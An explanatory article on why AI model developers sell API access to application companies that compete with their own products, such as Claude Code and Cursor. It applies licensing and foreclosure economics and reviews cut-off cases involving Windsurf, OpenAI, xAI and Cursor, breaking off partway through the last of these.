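# Selling AI models to competitors: why developers supply rival applications, and what their own products and consumer assistants gain them

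## What does it mean for an AI developer to supply its own competitors?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general-purpose AI models and sell them in two forms. Other firms buy access to a model and build it into their own software, while users buy finished software made by the model's developer. The two kinds of software often do the same job. For example, Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to the maker of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and it also sells Claude Code, a coding program that runs on the same models. A programmer who chooses Claude Code has less need of Cursor, so Anthropic competes for customers with a firm it supplies.

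A developer is a company that trains AI models, and an application company, such as Cursor, builds a product on models it buys. Some developers also have products of their own, such as Claude Code. Companies were supplying their competitors before AI. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) compares these arrangements with those of Amazon, which competes with the merchants on its marketplace, and of Apple and Google, which sell their own phone apps alongside other firms' apps in their app stores. All three have faced accusations of favouring their own products. The comparison is only partial, because an application company buys the core of its product, while a merchant on Amazon buys access to shoppers.

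### The layers of the business

The bottom layer of the business is computing power, supplied by data centres full of specialised chips. The model runs on those chips, taking in text and producing text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop as an agent. In coding, the harness sends the model the programmer's request and some of the code. If the model replies with an instruction to open another file or run a test, the harness carries it out, sends back the result and waits for the next reply. The user works with the application, which sits above the harness and provides the windows, accounts and bills.

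These layers can be replaced separately, as Cursor's recent history shows. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had acquired it. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build at the end of November but kept its harness. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the same harness now also runs a coding tool that SpaceX already had, which programmers operate by typing commands. That tool kept its old interface and now works with models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them.

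Developers measure use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and charge separately for tokens that go into a model and those that come out. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix, and the harness sends the model 200,000 tokens and gets 10,000 back over the whole job. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input costs 80 cents and the output 20 cents, for a total of $1. A real bill would probably be lower, because a harness resends much of the same text on every turn of the loop, and re-reading stored text costs only 20 cents per million tokens.

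A programmer who makes this request in Cursor on the $30-a-month individual Premium plan pays the dollar from prepaid credit, on top of the monthly fee, because the usage included in Cursor's current plans doesn't cover other companies' models. A business customer pays about five cents more, because Cursor adds 25 cents per million tokens on team plans. If Cursor buys from Anthropic at the list price, it passes on the whole dollar and keeps the monthly fee and, from business customers, the five cents. Anthropic then has to pay for the computing power used to produce the answer. Some of its capacity comes from SpaceX, which leases computing power to both Anthropic and Google while competing with them, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. Part of the programmer's dollar may therefore return to SpaceX, which owns Cursor.

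The programmer could instead choose Grok 4.7, a model that Cursor and SpaceX trained together. The same job would then draw on the plan's weekly allowance, or cost 46 cents once the allowance had run out, and none of the money would go to Anthropic. Cursor is therefore no longer just an application company. Its owner also develops models, so Anthropic is supplying a company that competes with it in both models and coding software.

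In Claude Code the chain is much shorter. The programmer pays Anthropic a flat $20 a month for the Pro plan, or $100 or $200 for Max, according to Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, a buyer's guide from a software vendor. Novita AI, another vendor, says all these plans include Claude Code, with more usage on the more expensive ones. Our bug fix adds nothing to the bill unless the programmer has reached the plan's limit. Anthropic still pays for the computing power, but it collects the whole payment and owns everything between the chips and the user.

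### How developers sell their models

The basic method is the metered API, an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model and receives the answers. A customer opens an account, gets a secret key that identifies it, and pays a published price for each token. Developers may also offer discounts or add other charges, such as the $10 per thousand web searches its models ran that Anthropic charged in mid-2025.

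In July 2026, the list price of a million output tokens was $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst note from the financial data company PitchBook. PitchBook also warns against reading much into these figures. A cheap model that repeats the loop many times, or fails and has to restart, can cost more per finished task than an expensive one. The quality of an application company's harness therefore affects how much it spends on models.

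A developer with a metered API can sell to a competitor's customers even without a special agreement between the two companies. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, but it reversed the decision on December 2. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that if the cutoff had gone ahead, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. They would then have bought the model directly from OpenAI and used it in Cursor's harness.

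Developers also sell through cloud companies, which offer a model alongside their storage, databases and other services. Emergent lists Claude Fable 5 as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, as well as Anthropic's own API. A business that already buys its computing from one of these cloud companies can add Claude without taking on a new supplier. Google lets its cloud customers buy Anthropic's models even though it sells its own Gemini models.

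Developers negotiate custom contracts with their largest buyers, and these can determine both the price and what happens to the supply when a customer becomes part of a rival. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, an August statement it has since reversed, OpenAI said it typically relies on such contracts with large partners to make sure that they keep to its terms of service and that the model is safe when very many people use it through the partner's software. Its contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel if Cursor's ownership changed, and capped the notice OpenAI could give. According to Constantin, the agreement that replaced the planned cutoff also has stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

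Subscriptions to a developer's own product work differently from all of these. The buyer is the person or business that will use the software, and usually pays a flat price with limits on use instead of paying by the amount used. But the categories overlap. Anthropic bills its usage-based enterprise plans at standard API rates for the Fable models, and holders of standard seats on its other enterprise plans need extra credits to use those models. Some subscribers use their Claude subscription inside other companies' programs. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that from June 15 it would put such use in a separate pool from use of its own tools, according to Zed (2026), which makes one of the affected code editors.

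Cursor, an application that also sells access to other developers' models, has adopted a similar pricing structure. Its flat fee covers the models that it and SpaceX make, and customers pay by the token for all others.

### How suppliers became rivals

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model through an API in 2020, when it had no mass-market product and outside firms wrote the applications. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a general chat assistant that it sold directly to the public. The leading developers then grew in different directions. Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, estimates that by March 2025 ChatGPT brought in 73% of OpenAI's revenue. By contrast, 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $1.1 billion a year, came from its API.

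Much of Anthropic's growth came from companies that made coding software. Its models were the default choice in Cursor and Windsurf, which are both code editors, and they powered Lovable and Bolt.new, which generate whole applications from a description. In February 2025 Anthropic, which earned four-fifths of its revenue by supplying other firms, released Claude Code and began to compete with some of its best customers. Asplund saw Claude Code as a direct competitor to coding agents such as Devin, but as both a competitor and a complement to editors like Cursor, because a programmer can run Claude Code in one window and an editor in another.

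The customers survived, at least at first. Brookings cites figures from the research firm CB Insights, from around the start of 2026, showing that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, told investors in mid-2026 that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," Semafor reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor that August, which suggests the business had not collapsed. We can't tell from this evidence how large Cursor would have grown without Claude Code.

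Other developers did the same. OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in 2025 and followed it in February 2026 with Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and supervise agents. Google has Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity for programmers and a set of office applications called Gemini Enterprise. Anthropic expanded beyond code in February 2026, when it released tools for legal and financial work, mostly as additions to Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, and shares of the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on. By July, Anthropic's products for lawyers and designers also competed with Harvey, which makes legal software, and the design company Figma. Asked why customers should trust Anthropic not to take their business,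 Mohiuddin acknowledged that it is both a laboratory that builds models and "a product company that has applications."

To explain why developers all moved into applications, Brookings draws on Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that if rival models become interchangeable, competition will push their prices down towards cost, and developers will need the better margins on applications to pay for their data centres. The argument depends on models becoming interchangeable, which is open to doubt. In PitchBook's July comparison, the most expensive model cost twelve times as much as the cheapest, and buyers do not normally accept such a difference between brands of a commodity. An explanation that assumes less is that developers could see from their own sales which applications people would pay for, especially coding, and wanted a share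 of that money.

### Who supplies whom

By December 2026 most of the large companies in the field were buying from a competitor, selling to one, or both. The table shows the main relationships.

| Supplier | Buyer | What the buyer does with the supply | Where the two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cursor (SpaceX) | Offers Claude models in its coding software | Claude Code against Cursor; Claude against Grok |
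| OpenAI | Cursor (SpaceX) | Offers the GPT-6 models, under the agreement of December 2 | Codex against Cursor; GPT against Grok |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Resells Claude to cloud customers through Foundry | Claude Code against GitHub Copilot; office assistants |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Has built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models since 2023 | ChatGPT and Codex against the Copilot products |
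| Google | Apple | Uses Google's models for its own AI features | Phones and assistants |
| SpaceX | Anthropic and Google | Run AI models on computing power that they lease | Grok against Claude and Gemini |

Microsoft both resells models and makes competing products, so its rows are easy to misread. For example, Microsoft 365, the suite that contains Word and Excel, has Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, but Anthropic also offers a version of Claude for it. Apple has the money to train a frontier model but, in Brookings' reading, preferred not to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one that would be much like the others.

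Few companies sell models of this standard, and estimates of their market shares are uncertain. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40% at the end of 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. These are the most quoted figures, but they are now a year old, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed large companies at about the same time. It found that OpenAI received roughly 56% of their spending. Each investor's figures showed the company it had invested in leading the market. Different methods may explain some of the gap, and a16z also found that Anthropic was gaining quickly, with 44% of the surveyed companies using Anthropic's models in live products or operations.

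The same survey article reproduces data from Yipit, a firm that tracks about a thousand mid-sized and large companies. Around 85% of them were customers of OpenAI and nearly 55% were customers of Anthropic, so many must have been paying both. A more recent figure, from 2026, comes from The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, which compares only AI startups and therefore leaves out Google. These figures don't establish which company leads, but they all indicate that two or three sellers take most of the money. An application company that wants a leading American model has to buy it from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, each of which sells its own coding tool.

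## Why would a developer sell its model to a rival?

A developer that sells its model to an application company earns money but also helps a competitor. Economists studied this trade-off long before AI, mostly in industries where companies license technology to firms that then compete with them. The chemical company Union Carbide, for example, licensed its process for making plastics so freely that critics accused it of reducing profits across the industry, including its own.

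### Licence fees and the cost of a new competitor

In *Licensing the market for technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (2003) explained why a company might license its technology to a rival. They divided the licence's effect on the seller's profits into two parts. The revenue effect is what the buyer pays the seller, and the rent dissipation effect is the profit the seller loses on its own product because it has one more competitor. A licence is worth selling if the revenue is larger than the loss.

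Whether a developer gains from selling its model to a rival depends largely on how many other companies already sell the product. The figures here are invented, but the reasoning is that of the simplest case in Arora and Fosfuri (1999), the working paper that preceded the article. All the firms make the same product at no cost, and whoever sells a licence collects the buyer's whole profit as a fee. Suppose a monopolist earns $900. If it licenses one other firm, the two together produce more, the price falls, and each earns $400. The former monopolist then has $800, including the fee, which is $100 less than it made alone, so it should keep the technology to itself.

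Now suppose two companies own equally good technologies and earn $400 each. If one sells a licence, three firms share the market and earn $225 each before the licence fee. The licensor keeps its own $225 and collects the licensee's $225 as the fee, so its total rises to $450. The other company's profit falls to $225. Licensing pays here because the other company bears much of the cost of the added competition and gets none of the fee.

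The other company can respond by selling a licence too. With four firms in the market, each earns $144, and each licensor makes $288. Both licensors would have earned more if neither had licensed, but a company that stopped alone would make only $225. Arora and Fosfuri concluded that owners of competing technologies might want to agree to license less.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a model good enough to run a coding agent. If only one of them did, it would have a strong reason to keep that model for its own coding program. But when one of them supplies a new coding program, that program also takes customers from the other two, so the supplier bears only part of the loss.

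Licensing is less attractive when competing products differ from one another. In Arora and Fosfuri's theory, a licensee makes the same version of the product as its licensor, so if the versions are very different, the licensee takes customers mainly from the licensor. This fits their research on the chemical industry, where companies licensed widely in fairly uniform products such as petrochemicals and pulp and paper, and much less in pharmaceuticals. By the same logic, a developer whose model is clearly the best for some job has more to lose from selling it than one whose model is much like the others.

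The seller's market position also matters. Research laboratories license more than large, established producers because they have fewer sales of their own to lose. Fosfuri (2006) later used the same two effects to study how much large firms license. Like those laboratories, OpenAI had fewer sales of its own to lose when it opened its API, because it had not yet launched ChatGPT. The theory also implies that a developer should become less interested in supplying rivals as its own products grow.

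An API differs from these licences in how the buyer pays. Arora and Fosfuri assumed that the licensee pays a fixed sum up front and can then produce as much as it likes. An application company pays for every token, so each extra task costs it money and it can't cut its own prices as far. Selling is therefore more attractive than in their theory, because the developer faces a weaker competitor than a patent owner would and can raise the price later.

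### Why a supplier benefits from good applications

A developer may also gain more directly from an application company's success. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) analyses companies that control a platform, meaning a product on which other firms build applications. In one example, a monopolist makes a game console that each buyer values at $100 if many firms compete to make games for it. If the console maker takes over the games business, the games are worse or more expensive, and each buyer values the console at only $70. The takeover then costs the console maker $30 per buyer, because it has to lower the console's price or sell fewer consoles. The takeover is profitable only if it brings in more than $30 per buyer from games.

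An AI developer is like the console maker when another firm writes a better harness for its model. The model becomes more useful, so customers buy more tokens or accept a higher price for them. The developer can still make its own applications. In the same example, the console maker could add some games of its own, raising the console's value from $100 to $105, and leave the other firms in business.

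Another reason for a supplier to make its own applications is to avoid a pricing problem that the French economist Augustin Cournot described in 1838. If a supplier and its customer both have market power and each adds a mark-up, the final price can be higher than a single monopolist would choose. Both firms then earn less than they could, and the buyer pays more. A developer that sells its own coding program adds only one mark-up.

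Farrell and Weiser listed eight exceptions to their argument, and several could apply to AI models. The most relevant is that an application's maker may start a competing platform, or help someone else to start one. Microsoft set out to undermine Netscape's web browser because programmers could have written software for the browser instead of for Windows, which would have made it easier for another operating system to compete. American film studios supplied programmes to the television networks and later started three networks themselves. Cursor likewise moved from applications into models when it trained Grok 4.7 with SpaceX.

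Another exception is when an application is valuable without the platform. Farrell and Weiser imagined a hotel at a beach resort that takes over the local restaurants. If it raises the price of meals, its guests will pay less for their rooms, but day visitors, who don't rent rooms, will pay more for lunch. A coding program that runs on several developers' models is like those restaurants. A developer that drove it out of business could earn money from people who had been using it with another developer's model.

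Suppliers may also refuse to open a platform because they fear being unable to close it again. For example, a supplier might be able to earn $10 per customer by taking over the applications, while leaving them to other firms would add either $6 or $12 per customer to the platform's value, with equal probability. If the supplier can change its mind, it should open the platform and take over the applications only if the gain turns out to be $6, which earns it $11 per customer on average. If it has to stay open forever, the average is only $9, so it does better to keep the platform closed and earn $10.

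Farrell and Weiser were thinking of American antitrust law, under which a company is more likely to get into trouble for closing an open platform than for never opening it. AI developers have used their contracts to keep the option of cutting off access. OpenAI's contract with Cursor, for example, let OpenAI cancel if Cursor changed owners. Such a term means the buyer could lose a model it has come to depend on, but it also makes the developer more willing to sell.

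These arguments depend on the supplier being able to collect its profit through the price of the input. Chicago School economists went further, arguing that a monopolist of an essential input gains nothing by excluding its customers, because there is only one monopoly profit to earn and the input's price can capture all of it. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) identifies a flaw in this argument. Once the monopolist has sold one licence at a high price, it is tempted to sell another to the first buyer's competitor. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay the high price. The monopolist can restore its profit by supplying only its own product, and consumers pay more as a result. Charging every buyer the same price has a similar effect, because each buyer then knows what its competitors pay. Developers that publish their token prices therefore have less need to exclude rivals for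 this reason than a supplier that negotiates every contract in secret.

Most inputs have some substitute, so Rey and Tirole also considered a customer that can turn to a second, less efficient supplier. They showed that a company with its own product will still supply its rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can produce a month's tokens for one user for $10, and that another developer sells equivalent tokens for $15. If the first developer refuses to sell, the application company buys elsewhere for $15 and keeps competing. If the first developer instead sells at $15 or just below, it faces the same competitor with essentially the same costs, but earns about $5 per user each month.

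Evidence from other industries doesn't show how often suppliers exclude rivals in practice. Rey and Tirole knew of only a few field studies of the modern theory of exclusion. Chipty found in 2001 that American cable operators that owned channels excluded rival channels. But Mullin and Mullin argued in 1997 that the railroads, which bought a lot of steel, benefited when US Steel took control of a huge supply of iron ore in 1905–06, although another economist disputed this.

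### The diversion test

These theories lead to a comparison that a developer can make for each application company it supplies. While it sells, it earns the API margin on each of the company's users, which is the price of the tokens they use minus the cost of producing them. If it stops, it loses this margin but earns the margin on its own product from those users who move there. The share who would move is the diversion ratio. Withholding the model therefore pays only if:

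diversion ratio × margin on the own product > margin on the API sale

Competition authorities make a similar comparison, which economists call "vertical arithmetic", when a supplier wants to merge with one of its customers. Pittman's *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* introduces the technique for readers without technical training.

The figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose a developer earns an API margin of $20 a month on each user of a rival's coding program, and $50 a month on each user of its own. The break-even diversion ratio is $20 divided by $50, or 40%. If the rival has 100 users, selling to it earns $2,000 a month. At a diversion ratio of 30%, withholding the model would bring 30 users to the developer's own program and earn $1,500, so the developer should sell. At 60%, it would gain 60 users and earn $3,000, so it should withhold.

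A developer can easily understate the margin on its own product by counting the API price of tokens as a cost. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a month, the computing power for one subscriber costs the developer $35, and support and other expenses come to $15. The margin is $50. If the developer's accountants charged the coding division the API price for the same tokens, say $55, the margin would appear to be $30 and the break-even ratio would rise to 67%. But the extra $20 is also the developer's profit. A user of its own product is worth more than a rival's user because the developer earns a margin on both the model and the application.

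The diversion ratio should also count only new business. Programmers who already use both Claude Code and Cursor might use Claude Code more if Anthropic stopped supplying Cursor, but many of them would pay no more than they do now.

Even at a diversion ratio of 60%, the developer may do better to raise its price than to refuse to sell. Each sale to the rival then costs the developer $30 in expected profit on its own product and brings in $20, so charging $10 more per user would make up the difference. If the rival can pay this and still make a profit, both companies do at least as well as they would after a cut-off. A developer that only wants to maximise its profit should therefore refuse only when the rival can't afford a price that would make the sale worthwhile.

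A second supplier can make withholding unprofitable by lowering the diversion ratio. Suppose 60 of the rival's 100 users would leave if the rival had no good model to offer. If another developer sells the rival an equally good one, 50 of those 60 might stay. The diversion ratio then falls to 10%, and withholding earns only $500. Competition between the two suppliers will probably reduce the API margin as well, but the margin would have to fall from $20 to less than $5 before withholding became profitable.

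Application companies have alternatives. In March 2026 Brookings judged that one cut off by Anthropic could switch to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google. If all three refused, it could use Chinese open-weight models. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking his firm's support was using one of these. Semafor reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had doubled its share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in the six months to July. But Brookings also noted that programmers inside large companies made little use of Chinese models, so an application company that sells to them may have fewer real alternatives than a startup does.

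The three American developers could change the result by all withholding their models at once. Suppose that each supplies 100 of a rival's 300 users. If one developer withholds alone, it gains 10 users and earns $500 instead of the $2,000 it earned by selling. If all three withhold and 180 users leave the rival, each developer gains 60 users and earns $3,000, which is more than it earned by selling. But if one developer then resumes sales and 250 of the 300 users stay with the rival as a result, that developer earns $5,000. Arora and Fosfuri describe the same incentive for technology owners to license. This incentive protects application companies as long as the developers decide separately, but it weakens if each expects the others to follow when it stops selling.

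### When computing power is scarce

The test so far assumes that the developer can serve every customer willing to pay. If its chips are fully occupied, tokens sold to a rival use computing power that could have served someone else, so the developer should compare customers by margin per unit of computing power. The table continues the invented example. The heavy subscriber pays the same $100 a month but uses twice as much computing power, which leaves a margin of $15.

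| Use of the computing power | Margin per month | Units used | Margin per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's user, through the API | $20 | 5 | $4 |
| Typical subscriber to the own product | $50 | 5 | $10 |
| Heavy subscriber to the own product | $15 | 10 | $1.50 |

If typical subscribers are waiting to join, 1,000 units of computing power earn $10,000 from them and only $4,000 from the rival's users. The developer should then serve its own subscribers first, whatever the diversion ratio is, because the people waiting will fill the places. A developer could therefore have a good reason to stop supplying a rival even if none of the rival's customers would switch to it.

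A chip shortage can also favour the rival. The developer earns only $1.50 per unit from heavy subscribers, compared with $4 from the API, so in a shortage it should tighten the usage limits on its own flat-price plans before it turns away customers who pay by the token.

A developer that can lease more computing power at a higher price applies the ordinary test with higher costs. If the extra capacity costs $2 more per unit, the margin falls from $20 to $10 on the rival's user and from $50 to $40 on its own subscriber, and the break-even diversion ratio drops from 40% to 25%. Expensive computing power makes withholding more attractive here because the API sale already has the thinner margin.

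A shortage that affects the whole industry also makes it harder for the rival to find another supplier. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) lists limited spare capacity among competing suppliers as one sign that a company has market power over an input. If Anthropic cut off an application company while OpenAI and Google had no spare capacity, more of the company's users would have to move to a developer's own product. But shortages end when new data centres open, and a large customer turned away for six months may have signed a long contract with another supplier by then.

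### Reasons outside the test

The test compares the profit from one group of users over a short period, but developers also have longer-term reasons to sell. The reason people raise most readily is the cost of training. According to Brookings, J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10% return on the infrastructure planned worldwide. Training costs matter if a developer is short of money and can't wait for its own product to grow, since API revenue arrives at once. But they don't change which choice earns more, because a training run costs the same however many people use the model afterwards.

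A better argument is that a developer can reach customers sooner through rivals than on its own. Arora and Fosfuri pointed out that demand for a new technology usually grows faster than a company can expand its own output, and that licensing puts the technology to use sooner. A developer needs time to hire sales staff, win the trust of large buyers and build features for each kind of work, while application companies may already have done this. The diversion ratio might be only 20% today, because the developer's own product isn't ready for most of the rival's customers, and rise to 60% in three years. In the meantime, the developer can earn money by selling to the rival.

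In some markets the developer may never be ready to compete with its customers. Semafor asked whether developers would earn more by helping the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell draft contracts, the architecture firm Gensler draw up plans and Pfizer discover drugs, or by doing this work themselves. Under the diversion test, selling the model is fairly clearly the better choice for drugs. If a developer stopped selling to Pfizer, hardly anyone would buy medicines from the developer instead, so it would lose the API margin and gain almost nothing. The case for selling is less clear in legal software, where Anthropic already has a product.

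Sales to other firms also help a developer learn what users want. It can see which kinds of application use more tokens each month without paying to build any of them, then decide where to make its own product. Buyers know this puts them at a disadvantage. Semafor noted that the engineers developers send to help customers install their models can look like scouts to a suspicious customer.

Withholding a model can also strengthen a competing developer. In the example with a diversion ratio of 10%, the other 90 users stay with the rival and use another developer's model. If that developer earns the same $20 margin per user, it gains $1,800 a month, which it can spend on training its next model. The rival might also train a model itself. Supplying the rival reduces both risks but doesn't remove them, since its profits from using the supplied model can also pay for training its own.

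A supplier can lose customers by competing with them. In the 1990s AT&T sold telephone equipment to American regional phone companies that were about to compete with it in phone service. Rey and Tirole argued that these companies might have bought their equipment elsewhere, for fear that AT&T would favour its own network, and that this could explain why AT&T split off its equipment business in 1995. Palm, which made early handheld computers, separated its operating system from its hardware, and Farrell and Weiser saw this partly as a way to reassure the firms that licensed the system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have instead added products of their own. They presumably expect to earn more from those products than they lose in sales to wary customers, most of whom could only switch to another developer with the same conflict of interest.

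Finally, a developer that sells both models and applications doesn't have to guess which business will earn the profit. *The Model Layer Has No Switching Costs*, a newsletter essay, argues that it will be applications. Like Kshirsagar, it expects interchangeable models to become cheap. It argues that customers can replace one model with another in an afternoon but find it hard to leave an application they have organised their work around. The essay predicts that by 2027 no major AI company will get most of its revenue from model access alone. It reports that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue by February 2026, nine months after its general release. That was still only 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total.

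If customers can switch models as easily as the essay claims, the API business will have thin margins, but withholding a model will achieve very little because the rival can replace it in an afternoon. A developer would then have good reason to build its own applications and no reason to stop selling to other firms. Withholding would make more sense if one model were much better than the rest and its developer already had a strong product. But that developer could also charge a high price for API access, so whether it should withhold the model would still depend on the diversion ratio.

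### How Anthropic explains its sales

Anthropic's executives have given several explanations for selling to competitors. Mohiuddin, who said that Claude Code had not killed Replit and Cursor, also said that the company was not trying to be "kingmakers" or "market replacers" and wanted to "elevate the floor of what's possible," Semafor reported. But if users of Replit and Cursor without Claude models would have switched to another model rather than to Claude Code, selling to the two companies was also the most profitable choice, and their survival is little evidence of Anthropic's goodwill. Selling its models in a market where it could gain by withholding them would be stronger evidence.

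Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that the API business was more durable than people think, according to *The Model Layer Has No Switching Costs*. His reason was that there will always be developers who want to try new capabilities before anyone has made a product from them. This fits the theory closely, since a model developer with no product of its own in a market has no sales there to lose. His argument is a weaker explanation for sales to Cursor, because Cursor does the same job as Claude Code.

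Amodei also said that Claude Code began as an internal tool, and that he decided to release it to the public after Anthropic's staff took it up quickly. If so, Anthropic didn't build it to push its customers out of the market. Even so, Anthropic has had more to gain from withholding its models from rivals since Claude Code became a large business.

Anthropic has been less willing to sell to companies that train competing models. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the code editor Windsurf, Anthropic's chief science officer said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," as Brookings recounts. OpenAI would have benefited from Windsurf's growth after the purchase. The diversion test leaves this out, since a change of owner would not by itself have altered the margin on Windsurf's users or the number who would move to Claude Code. Yet Anthropic still supplies Cursor, whose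 owner also trains models. Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to build competing products without its express approval, so it can sell to a rival for as long as the sale suits it.

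## When does a developer cut a rival off or keep its best model to itself?

Between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut off three customers: the code-editor maker Windsurf, OpenAI, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. Each of these customers either trained a general-purpose model to compete with its supplier's or had an owner, or a likely future owner, that did. None was an independent company that competed with its supplier only on applications such as Claude Code or Codex.

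### Windsurf

Windsurf made an editor much like Cursor and recommended Claude to its users. In the spring of 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic then withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

Anthropic almost certainly cut Windsurf's access to Claude in early June. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) first reported the cut-off on June 4, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took questions about it at a conference that same week. Brookings dates it to April, perhaps because news of the takeover came out that month (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

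Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough to meet demand. It removed Claude from its free plan and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. Users could keep using Claude in Windsurf by entering their own Anthropic API keys.

Anthropic said at the time that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships," as quoted in the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), Kaplan said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to serve customers who would keep working with it, and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. These two reasons support each other, because a supplier that has to turn someone away might well choose a customer that is about to join a competitor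 and will probably switch to the competitor's models. Windsurf objected that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

Brookings suspects that Anthropic had another motive, which was to protect Claude Code, a product only a few months old that it wanted to sell to the same programmers and businesses as Windsurf. Anthropic's decision to resume supply after Windsurf changed hands counts against this explanation. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and on July 11 Google hired its chief executive and several senior researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, then bought the rest of the company, and by July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Devin competes with Claude Code at least as directly as Windsurf did, so Anthropic would have had little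 reason to resume supply if it was trying to protect Claude Code. The shortage may also have eased, since Kaplan had said in June that Anthropic was starting to use a large new cluster of Amazon's chips.

Anthropic also kept supplying Cursor, a much bigger competitor. Kaplan expected to work with Cursor for a long time, even though his interviewer pointed out that it was building its own models. Revenue may help explain this. Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $4 billion in revenue in August 2025, according to Summarised Essays' *Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026). Windsurf's annualised sales were $82 million when Cognition bought it, so even if it had spent all of that on Claude, it would have provided only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

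We know little about where Windsurf's users went. The American Bazaar reported that one of them, the startup founder Ronald Mannak, switched to Cursor because it gave him easier access to Claude 4. Anthropic still sold the tokens he used, but he paid his subscription to Cursor, which also competes with Claude Code.

### OpenAI and xAI as customers

In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models in coding, writing and safety, Brookings reported, and Anthropic objected that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI was using Claude for research rather than building it into a product, so the cut-off was not over a competing application.

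A comparison shows a developer where its model is behind, and therefore what to work on. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is different but can use the same data. A developer that collects Claude's answers to 10,000 programming problems to grade them could also train its own model on them. Anthropic would have found it hard to tell from the outside whether OpenAI was comparing models or distilling Claude.

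The cut-off does not seem to have held OpenAI back for long, since by March 2026 Brookings considered GPT-5.2 as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been buying access to Claude through Cursor and using it to help train and test its own model. One of xAI's founders told staff that Anthropic's models had stopped responding and that the team would be less productive, according to The State of AI (2026). Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, so it seems to have had no complaint about the application and to have wanted to stop a competing lab from using Claude to build a better model.

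Such a ban is difficult to enforce because a laboratory's engineers can sign up for any product that contains the model. Dario Amodei has admitted that Anthropic isn't perfect at preventing competitors from using its models internally. The ban may have slowed xAI down but didn't stop it. SpaceX absorbed the company in February and in July released Grok 4.5, which it had built with Cursor.

### OpenAI and Cursor

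SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026 and completed the purchase on August 14. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed to end access on November 12. The contract's change-of-control clause gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel, so it had to decide before it could see how SpaceX would behave. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. Cursor could keep using the existing models until November 12 but would not get new ones such as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

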